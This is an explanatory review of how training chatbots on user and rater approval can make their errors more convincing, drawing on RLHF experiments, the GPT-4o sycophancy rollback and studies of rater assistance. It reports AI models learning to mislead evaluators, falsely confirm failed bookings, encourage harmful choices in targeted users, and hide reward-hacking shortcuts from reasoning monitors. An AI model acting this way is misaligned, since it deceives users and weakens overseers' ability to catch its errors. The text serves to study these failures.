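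Adjusting the rankings did not make them match a broad index of models' test results any better. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The small drop after adjusting for formatting alone could be due to chance. Stronger models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some evidence of quality along with the bias. Adjusting can't add information missing from the votes either, so it won't reveal a wrong date that voters overlooked in a plainly written answer.

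### What users are well placed to judge

Users know best what they wanted. A user who asks for three sentences and gets ten can see the failure at once, and her complaint is good evidence of it. The same goes for a tone she finds cold or an explanation she can't follow. Tastes also differ in ways a developer could hardly learn except from users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average voter slightly prefers answers with emoji and tables, but that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables.

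Usefulness is harder to judge on first reading, because some errors show up only when people use an answer. A developer could therefore learn more by asking for a rating the next day than by asking as soon as the user has read the answer, though the later rating would still miss errors that go unnoticed in use.

A specific complaint is more useful than a thumbs down because the developer can check it. One confirmed report of an invented court case is enough to show that the model invents cases, and the developer can then search other answers for the same fault. Complaints help developers discover kinds of error, but they are a poor measure of how common each kind is.

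A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's answers are correct. To estimate how many are wrong, a developer can pay experts to check a random sample. In the invented example, users made 10.5 justified complaints about 100,000 answers, and only one of those complaints was about a plausible error. Experts who checked a random 1,000 of those answers and missed nothing would find about 11 errors, 10 of them plausible.

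## What does a model learn when it is trained on approval?

A developer who judges a model by its ratings may misjudge it, and training on those ratings can also change which errors the model makes. Such training pushes approval up, and a model can gain approval by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that raters approve, and *c* the catch rate. Approval comes from the right answers that raters accept and the wrong ones that they miss:

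expected approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 95% of the right answers and catch 60% of the wrong ones. They will approve 78.5% of all answers. The table compares two ways of raising that figure.

| | Approval (%) | Wrong share of approved answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.5 | 15 |
| Accuracy rises from 70% to 75% | 81.25 | 12 |
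| Catch rate falls from 60% to 30% | 87.5 | 24 |

The fall in the catch rate raises approval more than three times as much as the rise in accuracy does, but it leaves people believing many more wrong answers.

A one-point rise in accuracy increases approval more than a one-point drop in the catch rate. Each extra point of accuracy adds *a* + *c* − 1 points of approval, here 0.55. This is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so accuracy raises approval only to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Each point off the catch rate adds 1 − *p*, here 0.30. The bottom row still gains the most approval because its catch rate falls by 30 points, a much bigger change than the five-point rise in accuracy. To gain as much approval through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 86% of the time.

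Which change is easier depends on the task. Getting more answers right may take knowledge or reasoning ability that the model doesn't have, whereas leaving out a contradiction or sounding more certain takes only different wording. The reward for being right also shrinks as errors become harder to see. Once the catch rate has fallen to 30%, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.25 points of approval. High accuracy, in turn, reduces the reward for making errors harder to see. If 95% of the answers were right, the same fall in the catch rate would add only 1.5 points of approval.

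A model can also gain approval by making its right answers easier to accept, which raises *a*. Clear writing does this and is a real improvement, but it also makes wrong answers more convincing.

### Selection without intent

None of this requires a model to intend to deceive anyone, because training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

Imagine a question that a model always gets wrong. Half of its answers contradict themselves, and raters approve 20% of those. The other half cite an invented statistic, and raters approve 60% of those. Overall, raters catch 60% of the errors. Suppose each round of training weights each kind of answer by its approval rate. The invented statistic will appear in 75% of the answers after one round and 90% after two. The catch rate will fall to 50% and then to 44%, although every answer is still wrong and the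 model has learned nothing about its raters. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also shift a model toward the kinds of answers that raters approve more often.

If some of the answers had been right, and raters had approved 95% of those, the right answers would have spread fastest. Training therefore pushes the model most strongly towards convincing errors on questions it can rarely answer correctly, and on questions where raters don't prefer the right answer when they see it.

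Researchers have begun to put such arguments into mathematical form. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Researchers can use it without first settling what the model's goals are.

### An experiment with human evaluators

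*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first direct demonstration that this kind of training can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one of its two tasks, based on the QuALITY reading test, a model received a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS set of programming problems, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

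The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model was trained on the judgements of people who assessed arguments of this kind without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers instead gave the reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this substitute agreed with their verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another.

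People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

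| Task and training reward | Accepted before RLHF (%) | Accepted after RLHF (%) | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 | 70.2 | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted 50% to 62% more of the wrong answers. In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Overall approval rose by 6 points in the first row, 9 in the second and 14 in the third, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

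The evaluators' comments explain some of the change. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some of the evidence it invented was nonsense. After RLHF, many of its glaring errors had become plausible, because it argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative.

Wrong programs also became harder to catch after RLHF. Earlier ones typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while later ones could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the later program passed 33% of the tests in APPS and the earlier one 58%, but the evaluator found the fault in the earlier program and missed those in the later one. The later programs also had a more tangled structure, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests instead of reading the code. Evaluators spent slightly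 longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the missed faults.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining errors misled people far less than those of the models trained on imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made those models' errors more misleading.

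The models were small and are now old. Each had seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The evaluators had limited time, and people with more time or skill might have caught more of the errors. The programming result is based on only ten evaluators and on a reward that did not come from humans.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that much of the reported effect may come from major bugs. They argued that these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings and trained a model again, they found no evidence for the original claims.

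The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the training, so the dispute is about what caused the model to write them. If bugs made the reward unusually easy to exploit, the experiment shows that a badly flawed reward can turn glaring errors into plausible ones, but not that ordinary RLHF does. One corrected rerun can't settle the question for the other two settings. Still, the rises of 24 and 18 points are not reliable estimates for a commercial chatbot.

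### Training on simulated users

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had already co-led an experiment on a closely related danger. Besides paying evaluators to judge answers to other people's questions, developers can train on ratings from users, which are free and come from the people the developers want to satisfy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users and rate a chatbot's replies. They then trained the chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

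In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error. During training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. Even a clever user would find a false confirmation plausible until they tried to use the ticket.

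Raters who approve wrong answers more often than right ones are worse for training than raters who can't tell them apart. Suppose users in this scenario approve 30% of honest reports that a booking has failed and 90% of false confirmations. Then *a* is 0.30, *c* is 0.10, and *a* + *c* − 1 is −0.60, so the chatbot's approval falls by 0.6 points for each point its accuracy rises. Fan and colleagues' participants showed a milder version of this pattern on hard exam questions, where they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

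Other scenarios involved advice and opinions. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them, so it learned to do so. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users respond this way. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions of their characters and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a change would hardly affect an average over all users. Paid evaluators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answers.

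The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking scenario, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples to the training did little to prevent harmful advice in the therapy scenario, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. But those tests often showed no change after the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them could have released the model with more confidence than before.

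When Williams and colleagues let the models write private notes before replying, some of the notes discussed manipulating the user, usually for the user's supposed benefit. These notes suggest intent but don't establish it, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from them.

The training used only simulated users, who gave the kind of feedback the researchers wanted to study. The experiment therefore shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how much real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce these effects. That is a fair reply for the therapy scenario, but they hardly need it for the booking scenario, where the error is hidden from all users.

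### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One case from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

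The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal useful on the whole, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Thumbs data was only part of the cause, and OpenAI didn't say how large a part. The update also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can measure the effect of the thumbs data by repeating the training without it.

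Several checks at OpenAI failed to stop the release. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well.

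The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. Users who reward flattery when their ratings train a model will also reward it when their ratings test the model. OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence, and the smaller group of expert testers provided it when they raised doubts.

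In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and give more weight to the opinions of people who try out a model. It also promised to hold back a model over problems such as hallucination, deception or unreliability, even when the A/B tests look good. It planned to try some updates early with volunteers.

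User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the fault, as one of the signals the company monitored over the weekend after the release. Excessive flattery is fairly easy to recognise, at least for users who don't enjoy it. If the same update had made the model slightly worse at dates or drug doses but just as pleasant to use, probably nobody would have raised an alarm in those three days.

### A penalty on written reasoning

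Penalties can also hide faults. In 2026 Google examined a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

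During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was disappearing. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

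In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

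This case is related to training on approval but isn't an example of it, because the penalty did not come from users. It also concerns what a model discloses about its methods, not whether readers can spot a wrong answer. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any product. In both cases, the training signal responds to the visible signs of a fault, so the model can satisfy it by removing those signs without fixing the fault.

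### When does approval reward accuracy?

Defenders of RLHF can point to the same formula. Whenever raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, even if they aren't experts, *a* + *c* − 1 is positive and a more accurate model earns more approval. Training on Arena votes would push a model strongly away from gross errors, but only weakly away from the small ones that voters hardly penalise.

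Laboratories also don't train on approval alone. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules with a signal for whether users like it. To see how much a mixture helps, suppose that a developer adds a check that always knows whether an answer is right, and calculates the reward as a weighted average:

reward = *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × accuracy

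Here *w* is the weight on approval. The table shows how many points of reward the model from the first example gains from each of its two changes.

| Weight on approval | Accuracy rises by 5 points | Catch rate falls by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.75 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 2.25 |

The accuracy gain brings the larger reward once the weight on approval falls below about 44%. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but the pattern fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which a new signal from users weakened the influence of the signal that had restrained sycophancy. Even at 25%, the model gets some reward for hiding its errors, but the better check means it gets more for correcting them, if it can.

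Real checks also miss errors. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was an automatic check, but it ran only two easy tests, and the trained model wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Expert raters will usually catch a larger share of errors than users do, but they catch fewer when they are rushed or outside their speciality. A check needs to catch the errors that users miss. If it misses the same ones, adding it to the reward does not remove the incentive to hide them.

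The newest models give far fewer wrong answers than those of a year ago, so whatever mix of training signals their developers use has not prevented large gains in accuracy. This is some evidence for those who defend training on approval, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors have become harder to catch, because accuracy tests count convincing and silly mistakes equally.

Training on approval makes a model more accurate when raters, or the checks a developer combines with their ratings, can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model can learn to give the right ones. It makes errors more convincing when neither the raters nor the checks can distinguish them, or when the model can't find the right answer but can find a wrong one that sounds better. Both can happen in the same training run. For example, a model's arithmetic may improve because a program checks every sum,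 while its career advice becomes more persuasive without getting any better.

Whether the booking chatbot learns to give false confirmations depends on what its reward includes. If the reward includes only the user's rating, a false confirmation scores higher than an honest answer. Adding the airline's own record of the booking to the reward lowers the score for a false confirmation, even when the user is delighted.

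## What helps people catch plausible errors?

Judging a remedy for missed errors requires knowing how it changes both the catch rate and false alarms. Many experiments report only one of these, or measure trust instead.

The simplest remedy is a line under the chat window saying that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how users respond to false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, ChatGPT's standard warning didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looks more promising, because they then know what to check, though the evidence is limited.

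### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the results converted into catch rates and false-alarm rates. Participants who chose the opposite answer to Theta's are counted as rejecting its answer.

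| What came with the answer | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8 | 32.8 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 17.2 | 21.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 31.8 | 26.6 | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1 | 20.1 | 3.0 |

When Theta gave only an answer, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants rated Theta's justifications 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

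Sources alone raised the catch rate by ten points and lowered false alarms by six. But chatbots normally explain their answers, so it is more realistic to measure the effect of adding sources to an explanation. Doing so raised the catch rate by only about six points and lowered false alarms by about two.

Most participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one caught the error 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. They also raised fewer false alarms when Theta was right. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the source was usually accurate and relevant.

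Links may also reassure people who don't open them. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that highly credible sources made people less likely to verify an AI's answer. Prompts to verify didn't make them check more. People checked more when they already doubted the answer, but that is little help with plausible errors, which are less likely to raise doubt.

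A visible contradiction can make people doubt a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People caught 30% of the errors with inconsistent explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions make people doubt right answers.

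Developers can't rely on users to catch errors by noticing contradictions, because training may remove the contradictions without correcting the answers, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

### A button that checks the answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in verification tool would make people more sceptical. They told 477 people that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted a question from a prepared list, received false information and rated the assistant's credibility. The assistant was more conversational for some participants than for others.

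Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to click it before continuing. The rest had no way to verify the answer.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State article, that people trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its claims were "ridiculously wrong", such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think this is because a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine without intuition or judgement. Higher trust doesn't mean that most participants believed the claim about ginger, but it suggests that an absurd claim is not glaring to everyone.

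The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so, while Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had one. Clicking a button to see whether evidence supports an answer takes less effort than reading a web page, which may explain the difference. But Liao and Sundar's participants saw only one answer, and people might click less often by their fiftieth answer.

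This experiment could not measure false alarms because every answer in it was false. A real tool would also make mistakes, and if it approved a false answer, users would probably believe that answer more firmly, just as readers found false headlines more believable when they carried no warning.

### Practising on an AI's mistakes

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people when to doubt an AI by having them look for its mistakes. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before this training and ten afterwards, and the AI was right on eight of the ten each time.

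Three of the four groups practised on eight more reviews, half of which had wrong advice. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right and immediately learned the answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table shows results for the three groups that practised.

| | Before practice (%) | After practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38 | 30 |
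| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 64 | 61 |
| Final answers that were correct | 67 | 63 |

People became less willing to accept right advice and no better at resisting wrong advice. Most of the changes could be due to chance, and the results supported none of the researchers' three hypotheses. Switching to right advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who practised on the AI's mistakes first.

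The practice may have led people to think the AI was worse than it was. Its advice was wrong half the time during practice but only a fifth of the time in the main task. Participants had already underestimated it, guessing it was right about 60% of the time when it was right 80% of the time. A practice set with the same error rate as the main task might have done less harm.

Participants also had little to check the advice against. The engineering students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment could compare a diagnosis with instrument readings, but nothing in a hotel review proves that its writer stayed there. Ground-truth feedback helped participants in the study by Jones and colleagues resist an adviser that was always wrong. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to tell good advice from bad when both came from the same AI.

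### AI help for reviewers

Developers can also use AI to help the people who rate its answers. As ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle, so raters find them harder to spot, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). OpenAI therefore trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in ChatGPT's code.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

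The models also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, and models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. The best compromise came from human reviewers who started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them. They caught more of the serious problems than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw its comments lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without such comments did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some reviewers may have believed a false objection. Still, some flawed answers had probably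 entered the training data with top ratings.

These models are now out of date. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings to test whether it would write better code. They warn that critics could remove some human biases from the ratings and introduce others.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that an AI assistant helped people check facts in AI answers more accurately. But people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

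### When help hides the errors that matter

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much larger test of AI assistance. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions resembling the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts, detecting deception and deciding whether an agent's plan is safe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

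The researchers tested two kinds of help. In *Top-N assistance*, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, with no indication of how confident the model was in each, to discourage people from simply choosing the model's top answer.

In *iterative subtask delegation*, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers to a smaller question mostly agreed, it filled in one of them for the person to edit. Otherwise it left that question for the person to answer. It then divided any unresolved parts further, or combined the results into a final answer for the person to review.

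The table separates the questions each model got right on its own from those it got wrong. The figures for the questions the models got right are calculated from other results in the paper.

| Type of help | Questions | Correct without help (%) | Correct with help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N (Sonnet) | Model wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| Top-N (Sonnet) | Model right | 76 | 84 |
| Top-N (Sonnet) | All | 62.5 | 61.7 |
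| Subtasks (Gemini) | Model wrong | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | Model right | 78 | 89 |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | All | 62.5 | 64.5 |

Overall accuracy barely moved, although people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the gains and losses with Top-N nearly cancelled out:

change in overall accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

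The help did harm on the questions that the model got wrong, which is where people contribute most to oversight. With a more accurate model, this harm would be even harder to see in the average. If Sonnet had been right on 95% of the questions and the other changes had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by about six points, and a developer who looked only at the average would have called the method a success.

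Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In some cases, Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Among people who chose from the list in those cases, only 11% picked the right answer on a deception test and 16% on a test of which replies people prefer, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice. The subtask method often left people with nothing to do but review. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had answered 96% of the small questions before people saw them.

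The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. However, a less able group would probably have done worse on both kinds of question. Here people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as you would expect if they were following the model.

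The figures are also only approximate catch rates, because people answered the questions themselves instead of judging the model's answer. Someone could distrust the model and still choose another wrong answer. The suggestions did not always match the answers used to sort the questions. On two of the eight sets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or asking them to answer before they see the AI's answer. Findings from Jain and colleagues support the first suggestion, but researchers still need to test both on errors that a model makes confidently.

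### Measuring what raters miss

A developer can estimate how many errors raters miss by planting some. Suppose that she hides 50 known errors among 1,000 real answers, and the raters catch 20 of the 50. Their catch rate is 40%. If they also find 36 errors in the real answers, and she confirms each one, she can estimate the total:

errors in the real answers ≈ confirmed errors ÷ catch rate on planted errors

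The estimate is 90 errors, of which the raters missed 54. It is rough because she planted only 50 errors, and chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 70 to 140. She should also include answers she knows are right, to measure false alarms. Because she knows the truth about all these answers, she can tell raters immediately how they did on them.

Planted errors give a good estimate of how many real errors remain only if the two are about as hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs were typically easier to spot than planted ones, but they used only natural bugs that raters had already caught. The result therefore doesn't show that natural bugs are easier to spot in general. If real errors are harder to catch than planted ones, the developer will underestimate how many remain.

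### Checks that don't rely on a reader's impression

Experts with enough time can do the calculation themselves instead of relying on their impression of an answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. A developer who paid experts to work through every such problem would spend far more on checking the answers than on producing them.

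Sometimes a developer can wait for the outcome, such as whether a repaired program keeps running for a month. Outcomes can expose errors that readers missed, but they arrive late and someone has to record them.

A computer can check mathematical proofs written in *Lean*, a language in which a program verifies every step. Chandra and colleagues cite an AI solution to the "dying percolation conjecture", a long-standing problem about random networks, that has a Lean version. The program can check a proof that is too long or dense for any reader to follow, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result.

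Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to check that this statement is the one they meant. A slightly wrong definition would be a plausible error, though reading a definition is usually much easier than checking a proof. The greater limitation is that most of what people ask chatbots, from career advice to the causes of a war, can't be written as a theorem.

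Many other automatic checks compare an answer with a reference answer, which may itself be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more of their problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found that the experts had made subtle, plausible errors in their solutions, despite working in their own fields. The experts corrected their solutions, which showed that the model's answer was right in every case.

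*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers marked wrong on six published physics tests. In the three tests based on public exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed 148 on the question, the reference answer or the grading program, and four on the model. One program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

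The physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had failed, so this doesn't mean that most reference answers are wrong. Such reviews also miss cases where the model's answer and the reference answer contain the same mistake, because the test accepts the model's answer and nobody looks again. These cases could become more common as experts use AI to prepare reference answers, which some of Chandra and colleagues' contributors did.

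Errors in reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers to 1,000 questions are wrong, and that a model's wrong answers never match the reference answers. If the model gets 700 questions right, the check will reject 321 answers, 21 of which are right. If it gets 980 right, the check will reject about 49, of which about 29 are right. Most of the rejections in the second case would be false alarms, and training on them would push the model away from correct answers.

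### Which remedies repair training?

Sources, verification buttons and descriptions of an AI's weaknesses mainly help the individual user. They improve the training signal only if a user who finds an error also reports it. Many will use the correct information without reporting the error, and any thumbs up they have already given will stay in the data.

Helping paid raters can strengthen or weaken the training signal their ratings provide. Under the approval formula, a model's reward for each extra point of accuracy depends on the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If raters had approved Sonnet's answers whenever they reached the same verdict as Sonnet, that difference would have been about 13 points without help and 4 with Top-N, so training on the assisted ratings would have rewarded accuracy only about a third as strongly. With Gemini's subtasks, the difference would have fallen from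 about 14 points to 11.

Planted errors show developers which raters and subjects to leave out of training, though they don't correct any ratings. Experts can't rate every answer, but their judgements on a random sample can show whether a reward model favours convincing mistakes. Developers can use recorded outcomes and machine checks directly in the reward.

Some checks help both users and training. A legal chatbot could look up every case in a database before citing it. Lawyers using it would no longer receive citations to cases that don't exist, and if the developer also used the lookup in training, the model would lose reward for inventing them. The lookup wouldn't catch a real case that the chatbot had misdescribed, so someone would still have to read the judgment.
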